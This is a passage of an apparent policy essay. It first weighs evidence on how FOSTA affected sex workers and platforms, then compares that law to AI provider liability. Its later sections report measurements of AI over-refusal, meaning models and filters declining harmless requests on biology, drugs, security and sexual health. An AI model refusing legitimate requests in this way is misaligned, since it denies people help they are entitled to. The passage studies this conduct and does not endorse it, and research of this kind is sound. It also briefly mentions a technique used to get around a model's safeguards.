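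The word "facilitate" raised doubts about safety tools as well as advertising. Many sex workers use "bad-date lists" to warn each other about clients who have been violent or refused to pay. Some also ask a new client for the names of other sex workers who can vouch for him. A prosecutor could argue that such tools facilitate prostitution because they make it safer. The tools that went offline after FOSTA passed included VerifyHim, a site for checking clients (Blunt and Wolf, 2020, *Erased*). Removing such material carried little legal risk, because FOSTA left the protection for good-faith removal in place.

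Some of what disappeared was advertising that Congress meant to suppress. Prostitution is illegal everywhere in the United States except parts of Nevada, and Jones (2022), in *FOSTA*, argues that the law harmed sex workers by design, since the crime it created applies to consensual sex work. The loss of an escort ad is therefore not always collateral censorship, a term that fits the loss of dating ads, safety information and forums for legal sex work much better. Losing an illegal ad can still endanger the person who posted it, and lawmakers should count that as a harm.

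### Separating FOSTA from the seizure of Backpage

FOSTA arrived after years of pressure on sites that carried sexual advertising.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2010 | Craigslist closes its adult services section after 17 state attorneys general demand it |
| June 2014 | Federal prosecutors charge the owner of MyRedbook, whose site the authorities seize that year |
| August 2015 | Federal agents and New York police raid Rentboy, a site used mostly by male and transgender escorts |
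| January 2017 | Backpage closes its adult section after a Senate subcommittee accuses it of facilitating trafficking |
| March 21, 2018 | The Senate passes FOSTA by 97 votes to 2 |
| By March 23, 2018 | Craigslist closes its personals |
| April 6, 2018 | Federal authorities seize Backpage, the largest US site for commercial sex |
| April 11, 2018 | President Trump signs FOSTA |
| December 2018 | Tumblr bans adult content |

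Prosecutors did not need FOSTA to close Backpage, which had become the market leader after Craigslist closed its adult section in 2010. They seized the site five days before FOSTA became law and charged its operators under older racketeering and money-laundering statutes.

GAO concluded that FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage came too close together to tell which one caused later changes in the market. But Craigslist and Reddit acted just after the Senate vote and two weeks before the seizure, so the seizure cannot explain what they did. The evidence that FOSTA led Tumblr to ban adult content is weaker. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its store in November 2018 after child abuse images appeared on the service, which gave Tumblr another reason for the ban.

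### What sex workers reported

The best-known study is the one by Blunt and Wolf for Hacking//Hustling. About 18 months after FOSTA became law, they circulated an online survey through Twitter and a coalition of New York groups, and 98 people answered. They then worked with an organization in western Massachusetts to interview 38 people, most of whom sold sex on the street and had little access to the internet. (The full report gives the size of this second group as 36 or 41 in some places.)

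Among the online respondents, 72.5 percent said their finances had become less stable since April 2018, and 81 percent had difficulty advertising. Nearly half could not afford an ad. One person reported a 58 percent fall in income in a year. Only 19 percent of the street-based respondents reported greater economic instability, and most of them did not know what FOSTA was. That difference is what one would expect if website closures caused the losses, but it does not show which closure was responsible. Forty percent of the online respondents had found more than half of their clients on Backpage, which the government would have seized even without FOSTA.

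The figures on violence are harder to interpret. In the online group, 36 percent had experienced violence before April 2018 and 33.8 percent had experienced it since. Blunt and Wolf describe the second figure in one passage as the share who reported an increase in violence, but in their table as the share who experienced any. The first figure covers a person's whole career up to 2018, and the second covers about a year and a half. If most respondents had worked for many years before 2018, their yearly risk would appear to have risen steeply, but Blunt and Wolf do not say how long respondents had worked. In the street-based group, the share fell from 22.8 to 13.9 percent, again over unequal periods.

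The survey had no comparison group and relied on respondents' memories. It recruited respondents through activist networks, where people who felt the law had hurt them may have been more likely to answer. The researchers say their sample does not represent all sex workers. They asked respondents to compare the periods before and after April 2018 because they could not separate the effects of FOSTA from those of losing Backpage.

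Interviews show how closing a website can make someone less safe. *Anti-Trafficking in the Time of FOSTA/SESTA* (Musto, Fehrenbacher and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 58 sex workers and trafficked people in New York and Los Angeles, and with 20 others, including police, prosecutors and service providers. Thirty of the 58 were transgender and 37 were migrants. A woman the researchers call Lily had used Backpage to leave a job with a boss and find her own clients. When it closed, she ran out of money and went to work in a massage parlour, where she was not free to go out and felt as if she were in prison again. Parco, a male migrant, had used Craigslist on a library computer to screen clients, which he considered much safer than meeting them on the street.

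Losing the website left Lily more dependent on a manager, contrary to the purpose of anti-trafficking law. The researchers attribute her experience and several others to FOSTA, but these accounts concern the loss of Backpage. The researchers also chose participants for what their experiences could reveal about policing and exploitation, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common such experiences were.

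Eichert (2020) interviewed male escorts, some of whom could still screen clients before meeting them because they could advertise on European websites. One had his nose broken while working on the streets of San Francisco in the 1990s, but he had met no violent clients in the past decade, when he was advertising on a Dutch site. The harm from shutting down a site therefore depends partly on whether a foreign site serves the same users. Eichert also argues that Congress debated the law with a rigid idea of who could be a victim of sexual violence.

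### Did marginalized sex workers lose more?

Many critics say that FOSTA harmed transgender people, disabled people and people of colour the most. Jones reached that conclusion after interviewing 34 transmasculine and non-binary escorts in eight countries. Many of them brought up FOSTA without being asked, and the interviews suggest that the US law also affected workers in other countries. But Jones interviewed no cisgender escorts for comparison, so the interviews alone cannot show that transgender workers lost more.

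*440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong* (2024), by Majic, Ditmore and Li, reports a larger survey that did compare groups. The researchers collected responses from across the United States in the first half of 2023, offering $20 for a completed questionnaire. They quickly received 2,850 responses, many of which looked fraudulent. They checked locations and internet addresses, ran a second round with individual links, and kept 440 responses.

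Of these respondents, 78 percent had been deplatformed, meaning that they had lost access to at least one platform. The paper reports that 88 percent of this group also lost income, although its breakdown by disability implies about 84 percent. Nearly a third of those who answered a follow-up question said that their income had never recovered. Of the 52 people who answered a question about money left in a closed account, 36 said the payment company had kept it, and only 14 of those 36 had got it back.

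Contrary to expectations, Majic and colleagues found no significant relationship between losing a platform and race, gender or disability. Among disabled people, 31.5 percent reported no drop in income afterwards, compared with 12.3 percent of people who did not identify as disabled. The researchers suggest this may be because disabled workers already earned very little. But respondents who were neither cisgender nor trans women were more likely to feel anxious, watched or less safe after losing a platform, as were people of colour who were not Black.

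A university press release about the survey, *Deplatforming puts sex workers at risk, study says*, quotes Ditmore as saying that income loss was more likely for workers who were non-white, gender-expansive or disabled. The paper contradicts this for all three groups.

These results are open to dispute. The survey combined small groups into broad categories, which could hide differences between them, and it included only people who had worked online at some point. Respondents reported whether they had ever lost an account for any reason, so the survey does not measure the effect of FOSTA. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which was then challenging FOSTA in court, helped fund the survey. The absence of the expected inequalities is more credible because that finding did not help the foundation's case.

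The evidence that sex workers lost advertising and safety tools after FOSTA is much stronger than the evidence about which of them lost the most. Even if the losses were evenly spread, the law could still have severely hurt sex workers, who as a group have less income, legal protection and public sympathy than most internet users.

### Craigslist and homicide

One claim in the debate is that online sex-work advertising prevented murders. Craigslist opened its erotic services section in different cities at different times between 2002 and 2010. In *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women* (2017), Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp used those dates to compare cities that already had the section with cities that did not. They estimated that the section reduced homicides of women by 17.4 percent. Newspapers and campaigners soon cited this figure against FOSTA.

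Feifer and colleagues criticized the study in 2019, pointing out that a revised draft had lowered the estimate to 10 percent and dropped an earlier finding about rape. They also objected that the study counted murders of all women, because no reliable data exist on murders of sex workers. More than half of the women murdered in the United States are killed by a current or former partner, so other changes in domestic violence could have affected the results. The critics did not think that evidence from the early 2000s could predict what would happen after 2018, when people used the internet very differently.

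The economists' final, peer-reviewed version, *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (2024), estimates that the section reduced female homicides by 12 to 18 percent and reported rapes by 7 to 9 percent. It suggests that more sex workers met clients indoors, screened them better and found suitable ones more easily.

The study has been peer reviewed, which addresses one of the critics' complaints, and its comparison of cities where the section opened at different times helps rule out a national fall in murders as the explanation. But the size of the effect is still hard to believe. Even if Craigslist prevented every murder of the women it protected, those women must have made up at least 12 percent of all female victims for homicides of women to fall by 12 percent. The study is better evidence that online advertising made sex work safer than of how many lives the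 advertising saved.

It also concerns the opening of one free website. The 2018 closures may not have had an equal and opposite effect, because some workers moved to other sites and others already had regular clients. None of this research gives a reliable count of deaths or assaults caused by FOSTA.

### The market after the shutdowns

Commercial sex remained online after FOSTA. GAO found that many operators moved their servers and domain registrations abroad, mainly to Europe, and that no single site replaced Backpage. In November 2020, its investigators examined 27 sites that still served the US market. Nineteen carried mainly advertising, five were "hobby boards" where clients review sex workers, and three were "sugar dating" sites, which arrange paid relationships.

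Hobby boards grew after 2018, partly because scams became more common on the advertising sites. The head of childsafe.ai, a company that monitors the market, said the new sites may have been unable to attract or afford staff who could screen ads as Backpage had. Clients therefore relied more on each other's reviews of sex workers, while sex workers lost some of the sites where they had reviewed clients.

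The move abroad also made investigations harder. According to a 2019 FBI document, the bureau's ability to find trafficking victims and perpetrators decreased significantly after the seizure of Backpage. Investigators knew how the site worked, and it generally responded to legal requests for information. Foreign operators may ignore such requests, and getting help from another government can take months or years. The FBI also saw traffickers making more use of social media and dating apps, where encryption and disappearing messages can hide evidence.

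It is not known whether trafficking fell afterwards. The internet was traffickers' main way of finding buyers in 390 of the 466 federal cases active in 2019 for which this information was available, although some of those cases began before the shutdowns. Federal prosecutors had been bringing fewer trafficking cases each year since 2015, well before FOSTA. Case numbers depend on what prosecutors do, so they don't measure how much trafficking takes place. Blunt and Wolf say there is no evidence that FOSTA curbed trafficking. The studies discussed here offer no such evidence, but they didn't measure trafficking directly. A scattered market full of scams could have made it harder for traffickers to find buyers, just as it did for independent workers.

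### The case for the law

Supporters of FOSTA were responding to a gap in the law. Three women sued Backpage because traffickers had advertised them on the site when they were minors. They argued that Backpage had designed its posting rules to help traffickers. In *Doe v. Backpage* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred their claims even if this was true. A Senate subcommittee then found that Backpage had published ads after deleting words that suggested the person advertised was underage.

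Senator John McCain, who co-sponsored the legislation, called it disgraceful that Section 230 had protected Backpage from liability. The New Republic disputes this because prosecutors could use other laws. Both have a point, since Section 230 blocked cases brought by victims and most state authorities but never those brought by federal prosecutors. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) recounts that supporters also expected FOSTA to give police better tools against websites used for commercial sex.

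Prosecutors have made little use of those tools. The Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against operators of commercial sex sites from 2014 through 2020, mostly under racketeering and money-laundering laws. In June 2019 it first charged someone with the new crime FOSTA created, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count before it reached the jury. In June 2020 prosecutors charged Wilhan Martono, the owner of CityXGuide, with the aggravated version of the crime. He argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and broad, but a federal court in Texas rejected that argument in January 2021, and he later pleaded guilty.

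Officials told GAO that the law was new and that older charges had worked well. They still saw some value in FOSTA, because it carried a longer maximum sentence than the other statutes usually did and an additional charge gave them another chance of a conviction. Gretta Goodwin, who was responsible for the GAO report, told Filter that it might be too early, after only three years, to call the law useless.

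Victims had gained even less by then. GAO found only one person who had sought damages for the new crime by March 2021. The court dismissed that $26 million claim on grounds that included judicial immunity, so the case showed little about website liability. Suits under the older trafficking statute are more common, but the strict test in *Does v. Reddit* makes them hard to win against websites.

A trafficking victim won an important ruling in *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023) that did not depend on FOSTA. A federal appeals court allowed the victim to sue Salesforce, which had sold customer-management software to Backpage. The court held that the claim did not treat Salesforce as a publisher, so Section 230 did not apply. A model provider has a similar relationship with a deployer, and the case suggests that a victim could sometimes sue a supplier for supporting a harmful business without showing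 that the supplier wrote anything.

The small number of prosecutions doesn't capture FOSTA's full effect, because a site that leaves the market before it is charged creates no case for GAO to count. Craigslist, for example, closed its personals before the president had signed the bill. The threat of prosecution may also have deterred sites that knowingly profited from trafficking, which would be a real benefit, but these sources contain no estimate of how many it stopped.

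### The Woodhull case

In June 2018 the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, a sexual rights group, challenged FOSTA together with Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and two individuals, Alex Andrews and Eric Koszyk. Andrews ran a website where sex workers could review organizations that offered them help. Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, had found clients through Craigslist. He lost that way of advertising a lawful business when Craigslist stopped accepting personals and ads for therapeutic services.

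The plaintiffs argued that nobody could tell what the law prohibited and that it covered a great deal of protected speech. A trial judge dismissed the case in September 2018 because he thought the plaintiffs faced no credible threat of prosecution. The federal appeals court in Washington revived it in January 2020, but the trial judge ruled for the government in 2022.

The appeals court upheld FOSTA in July 2023, in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States*, but read it much more narrowly than many websites had feared. It held that promoting or facilitating prostitution means aiding and abetting it, so a defendant must intend to help someone commit prostitution. Under this reading, the law does not cover general advocacy for legalization, advice to sex workers on how to protect themselves from abuse, or the preservation of old web pages for historical purposes.

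On this reading, a site like Andrews's faces little legal risk. But the ruling came more than five years after the closures, and it does not bind other appeals courts. Sites had no obligation to reopen what they had closed, and Craigslist's personals did not return. Congress could have written the same limits into the statute in 2018 with almost no effect on the prosecution of sites like Backpage, whose operators were accused of knowing exactly what they sold.

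### From websites to chatbots

A law on AI misuse could create the same uncertainty about what counts as knowledge. Any company with millions of users knows that some of them will misuse its model, just as Craigslist knew that some personal ads offered sex for money. If a statute punished providers for "knowingly facilitating" crime, it could be unclear whether this general awareness was enough to make them liable. Their lawyers would probably assume it was until a court ruled otherwise, especially if the provider's own safety records described the misuse.

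An AI provider that cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones may likewise switch off a whole feature, such as editing photographs of people or discussing sex. This is most likely when the feature earns little and removing it would not damage the company's main product. OnlyFans, a subscription site that sex workers helped to build, shows how much revenue matters. In August 2021 it announced a ban on sexually explicit content under pressure from banks, but reversed the ban within a week after creators and customers objected. Craigslist had no comparable income from its personals to protect.

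The political influence of the people affected also matters. FOSTA passed the House by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, despite widespread warnings from legal experts, civil rights groups and advocates for sex workers (Fight for the Future, 2025). A person whose work is illegal takes a risk by complaining to a member of Congress or a newspaper. Some sex workers still organized. Half of Blunt and Wolf's online respondents became more involved with other sex workers after the law passed, and *Sex workers, online platforms, and deplatforming* (Majic and Ditmore, 2026) finds that losing access to platforms led some to share legal information and calls to action. But this did not persuade Congress to repeal the law. People who ask a chatbot about illegal drugs or their immigration status may find it just as hard to defend their access to useful answers.

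The comparison has limits because a chatbot does not connect its users with each other. Backpage was valuable because clients were there, and a bad-date list works only if other sex workers contribute to it, so one person cannot rebuild either after a site closes. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to screen a client, the user may be able to get the same advice from another model, a website or a colleague. A refusal can still be dangerous for someone who has nobody else to ask.

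A chatbot provider also has more choices than Craigslist had. It can train its model to refuse to write an ad selling sex with a 15-year-old and still explain to an adult sex worker how to arrange a safety call with a friend. Craigslist's moderators saw only a short ad, which usually didn't show whether someone had forced the person in it to sell sex. A chatbot can ask what the user needs before deciding whether to help, although a trafficker can lie.

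## How AI providers refuse, and whose legitimate requests are refused

A model provider can refuse requests in ways that range from setting a rule about one kind of answer to withdrawing a whole feature. Each of these measures blocks some lawful requests, and a provider that fears liability can make any measure stricter.

### From a written rule to a closed feature

A provider usually starts with a written policy on what its model may help with. If the policy is too broad, even a model that follows it perfectly will refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI's earlier policy on crime required a refusal if a prompt sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. OpenAI now judges the answer by whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). A car owner can therefore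 get an overview of how thieves commonly steal cars, but not working instructions.

The provider then trains the model to follow the policy. This training can lead the model to treat a word such as "kill" as dangerous, whatever the sentence means. The provider or a deployer can also make a trained model more cautious with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

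Filters are usually separate, smaller models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model instead. People asking about a lab result or a symptom often got the weaker model's answer. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut the number of requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. The company kept a safety margin, so the filter still stops some requests that are very likely harmless.

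OpenAI applies stricter rules to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, on subjects that include sexual content and eating disorders, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.) The stricter rules will also apply to any adult whom the system mistakes for a minor.

OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it flags as potentially high risk. Dual-use requests have both legitimate and harmful applications. A security tester's account may look much like an attacker's, so the model can refuse legitimate requests from people whose job is to prevent attacks. Banning the account is more restrictive, because the user also loses help with unrelated tasks such as tax forms and homework.

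A regional block cuts off everyone in a country whose law worries the provider, and withdrawing a feature removes it for users everywhere. Both measures affect people whose use no law forbids. They cost the provider little and don't require it to judge individual requests.

Providers combine these methods. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes layers of trained refusals, filters and later detection of misuse. A lawful request must pass every layer that operates before the answer arrives, so testing only one layer can miss many refusals.

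### XSTest and OR-Bench

Researchers measure over-refusal by writing prompts that resemble harmful requests but are safe to answer, then counting how often a model declines. In one example, the owner of a small shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A thief might want the same list, but common methods are widely known and the shopkeeper has an obvious use for them.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, and others place violence in a video game or ask for a definition. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Two annotators judged each response.

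Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 percent. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned against illegal substances. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14 percent. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent of the safe prompts, mostly questions about private details of fictional characters. A small model from the French company Mistral almost never refused, even on the most unsafe prompts.

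In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process by having one model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones, then using three others to discard any that still seemed harmful. They tested 32 models on the resulting 80,000 prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49 percent.

Across the 32 models, those that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). This resembles the earlier filter example, where each stricter setting caught more of both, but the correlation compares different companies' models at one time. It does not show that a company must refuse more harmless requests to make its next model safer. Cui and colleagues found that newer models usually refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors.

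These percentages are also far higher than an ordinary user would experience. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of natural prompts produces very few refusals, so they had to create difficult ones.

### Current refusal rates

Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. By 2024 a newer Llama model could properly answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, and current models do better on similar tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for harmful and harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives both kinds of error for four models, first without a system prompt and then with the one used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

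| Model | Unsafe responses to harmful requests, no system prompt | The same on claude.ai | Over-refusals, no system prompt | The same on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to over-refuse. For Fable 5.1, unsafe responses fell by almost five percentage points, while over-refusals rose by a third of a point. But far more people ask harmless questions than harmful ones. If users sent 10,000 harmless requests on sensitive topics for every 100 harmful ones, the system prompt would prevent about five unsafe responses and cause 34 needless refusals. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the five unsafe responses would do.

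Anthropic ran these tests without the additional filters it uses in production, so they measure the trained model and not the whole product. Fable 5 over-refused 0.01 percent of the time in the table, but the testing company Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100 percent on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 switched to a weaker model on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index. The testers used different questions from Anthropic's, including harder scientific ones, but the filters explain much of the gap. A court or regulator that relied on the 0.01 percent figure would badly underestimate how often Fable 5's users met a refusal at launch.

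OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its two predecessors and is more helpful with legitimate ones. It presents the comparison as a chart and, like Anthropic, tests the model without the surrounding safeguards.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models from the outside in May 2026, using 47 sets of three requests about protein design. Within each set, only the target changed. One set asked for a molecule that would bind to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on a US government control list. The models' refusal rates across all the requests ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent.

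A low refusal rate sometimes meant that a model also accepted harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 more requests that explicitly aimed at harm, and tried each five times. Three of the most permissive models refused only one of those 75 attempts. To measure how well each model told the requests apart, the researchers subtracted its refusal rate for harmless requests from its refusal rate for toxin-type requests. Grok 4.20 did best on this measure, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the riskiest requests.

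The researchers all work for a company that applies AI to science, so they have an interest in fewer refusals. Their measure also counts refusing the third request in each set as correct, although that request still has a legitimate research purpose. But the range from 1 to 95 percent is much too wide for these problems to explain.

Refusals may matter more as people use AI agents to carry out many steps of a task. A scientist can rephrase a question that a chatbot declines, but one refusal can stop an automated design process halfway. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of such processes in which three of six leading models refused every task.

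### Safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI changed how it trains its models to handle doubtful requests. Its earlier models learned to judge the user's intent from the prompt and then either comply fully or refuse. This works badly for dual-use questions, because the prompt often gives no reliable sign of intent. Under the new method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, the model tries to help as much as it safely can. It may answer in full, give only general information, or decline with a reason and suggest an alternative.

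Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI describe how the training rewards this. One automated grader gives each answer a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score *h* on the same scale. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose a response's reward is its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score. A bare refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness earns 0.1. Detailed instructions for a crime might score 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, which earns 0. An answer that oversteps slightly, with 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, earns 0.45. A general explanation that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it.

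The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of the training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new version answered dual-use prompts more safely than the old one, and other prompts about as safely. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, because it offered warnings and alternatives where the old version only refused.

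Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts on topics related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the new version's answers as safe, against 87 percent for the old one. They found the new version more helpful 53 percent of the time and the old one 30 percent, and the rest were ties. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the new method, also beat the older o3 on both safety and helpfulness, but the two models differ in many other ways.

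OpenAI was testing its own method, and most of the improvement in helpfulness came on prompts that the graders considered malicious, rather than on requests from the legitimate users who concern critics of over-refusal. However, Yuan and colleagues say that their classifier sometimes labelled arguably dual-use requests as malicious. The scale also awards three points out of four for a suitable alternative. A professional who needed one specific figure could receive a polite explanation and a list of standards to consult, and the answer would still be graded as fairly helpful.

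Partial answers also make over-refusal harder to measure. In RefusalBench, half of the 18 leading models often helped with the riskiest requests but left out important parts or added heavy caveats, which a count of outright refusals does not include. If providers replace refusals with partial answers, their published over-refusal rates will fall faster than users' losses do.

Even so, the controlled experiment is good evidence that a provider can reduce both kinds of error at once. Other research supports this. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changes the wording of refusals in the training data, in some cases keeping only the explanation, to reduce false refusals. The change had almost no effect on the models' general abilities, as measured by six standard benchmarks. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model towards explaining a refusal and offering something useful, without changing which requests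 are allowed.

This weakens the simple theory that a liable provider can reduce harm only by moving to a stricter setting. However, a provider that is sued still has to choose a setting for the model it already has. In some areas, refusing more harmful requests also still means refusing more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate requests.

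### Who is refused

There is much less evidence on whether models refuse some people more than others. A controlled test would send the same question many times and change one detail about the user, such as a stated religion or a spelling typical of a dialect. XSTest, OR-Bench and RefusalBench instead change the request and leave the user anonymous, so they can't show whether models respond differently when a transgender or Muslim user asks the same question.

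*HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 2 percent of the time in Zulu (eight answers) and 1.5 percent of the time in Swahili (six answers), but never in English or German. These two African languages accounted for nearly all of its refusals, which numbered about 16 in 3,600 answers, or 0.44 percent. The disparity is real but small, and the newer models in the test almost never refused. *HealMed* counted only explicit refusals, and a Zulu speaker may lose more from a vague or mistaken answer than from a rare refusal. The comparison of languages also cannot show how models treat dialects of English.

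XSTest included absurd questions about real groups, such as why gay people cannot travel through time. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 16 percent of these. It refused 60 percent of questions that applied the language of real discrimination to things like white grapes, so discriminatory wording seems to have triggered refusals more than mentions of minorities did. GPT-4 refused none of the questions about real groups. Each category had only 25 prompts, and absurd questions about gay people are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a teenager's question about coming out.

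Refusals of sexual health questions are even harder to assess. OR-Bench has a category for sexual topics, but its refusal rate for that category does not distinguish questions about contraception from requests for erotica. OpenAI tests how closely GPT-6 Astra follows the company's stricter limits on sexual content for teenagers, and reports an improvement. But a model that refused every question about sex would also follow those limits, so the result does not show whether teenagers can get the information they need.

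Drug use is the clearest example of a loss that over-refusal rates miss. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, without a system prompt, sometimes refused a request about drugs and then described how to reduce the danger. In one case it would not name a dose for injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders often marked such answers as failures because of the practical detail, even if the model had discouraged drug use. Requests about illegal substances accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on harmful requests, and the claude.ai system prompt substantially reduced the pattern.

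Many public health workers would call that answer good harm reduction. Because Anthropic classed the original request as harmful, withholding the safety advice improves the safety score and is never counted as an over-refusal. Anthropic says it deliberately grades conservatively to expose more possible problems. Providers differ widely on this subject. In an older test that Weidener and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 percent of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all.

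The available refusal rates for abuse survivors and people in distress are low. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.17 percent of harmless prompts about child safety and 0.45 percent of those about suicide and self-harm. It refused none about eating disorders, including questions about treatment and recovery. Anthropic found that when the model refused requests involving child abuse, it often directed people to support for survivors. But Anthropic wrote the prompts and decided which were harmless, and a survivor's own account may be more graphic than a test prompt.

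The best evidence concerns security work. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which most companies sell their software. Attackers are less likely than legitimate users to have the source code, so the rule mainly hinders attackers, but Anthropic accepts that it also stops some innocent users. These would include researchers checking products whose source code is secret. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

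Biologists and security researchers are not the marginalized users that critics of liability usually have in mind. Unlike those users, they can avoid some refusals by being vetted. Anthropic gives vetted individuals and organizations access to Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for work in their field. A university laboratory can prove what it does, but a person who injects drugs, or a sex worker who wants advice on screening clients, has no professional licence to show and may not want to give a company their name.

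It is therefore plausible that over-refusal falls mainly on marginalized people, but this has been poorly tested. The surveys of sex workers after FOSTA had faults, but they recorded what the people affected said they had lost, while refusal benchmarks count responses to prompts that researchers or other models wrote.

### People harmed when models comply

Refusals also protect people, often members of the same groups. A woman who has left a violent partner may want a model to explain how her phone could reveal her location, and she needs it to refuse when he asks for help finding her. OpenAI's policy forbids its models to help locate other people's private information, and a careless version of that rule could deny her the explanation.

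Women and LGBTQ people are frequent targets of sexual deepfakes and online harassment, so a permissive model can harm the same people a cautious one would inconvenience. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 would help build systems for producing or spreading sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. A small number of responses gave some technical help under limited conditions, less often with the production safeguards in place. The model had a near-zero rate of over-refusal, but in longer simulated conversations without a system prompt it handled tracking and surveillance less well than Mythos 5 had, which matters a great deal to victims of stalking.

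Sometimes the user and the victim are the same person, as in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In simulations of these conversations, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60 percent of cases without a system prompt and in 94 percent on claude.ai. The first figure has a margin of error of 14 points, but the difference is still large. Refusals of harmless prompts on the subject rose only from 0 to 0.45 percent. A deployer that uses the model without instructions like claude.ai's would leave its users much less protected.

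A single refusal rate is a poor guide to whether a provider has found the right balance, because the harm from refusing legitimate requests and the harm from fulfilling harmful ones vary by topic. An average over 16 policy areas counts a refusal to undress someone in a photograph the same as a refusal to explain how to recognize an overdose.

Weidener and colleagues note that leading providers now compete openly to refuse fewer legitimate requests. That competition does little for people who may never have been a provider's customers, such as the woman in a deepfake its model produced or the victims of a shooting.

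### Why providers refuse

Providers would refuse some requests even if nobody could sue them. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology queries on Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic, and cites the danger of biological weapons. It gives similar reasons for its broad cybersecurity filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld an equally capable model from the public because it was so good at hacking.

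Governments can also demand stricter filters without using liability. In 2026 the United States imposed export controls because of a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model returned in July with a new filter that stopped the technique in over 99 percent of cases. A company that may lose permission to offer its main product has a stronger reason to over-block than one facing a single claim for damages.

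Other limits served Anthropic's own aims. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) points out that Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop other advanced AI systems when it released the model. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might have weaker safeguards. It also has a commercial interest in this limit, since its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

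At first users could not see when these limits applied, so they might have blamed a poor answer on the model's ability. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this the damaging part of the safety story. Within days Anthropic apologized and said that flagged requests would visibly switch to another model (Willison, 2026). Anthropic said it had chosen hidden limits partly because it could target them more narrowly and so affect fewer innocent requests. Visible limits may therefore cause more refusals, but users can notice them and object.

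Concern for reputation can lead a company to make its model refuse more after a newspaper prints a shocking answer, or less after users mock a silly refusal. According to Röttger and colleagues, Llama 2's developers dropped its original system prompt after criticism that included an early version of the Röttger study. Advertisers could similarly influence chatbots that carry ads, since brands tend to avoid sex, drugs and violence, but these studies do not measure this influence.

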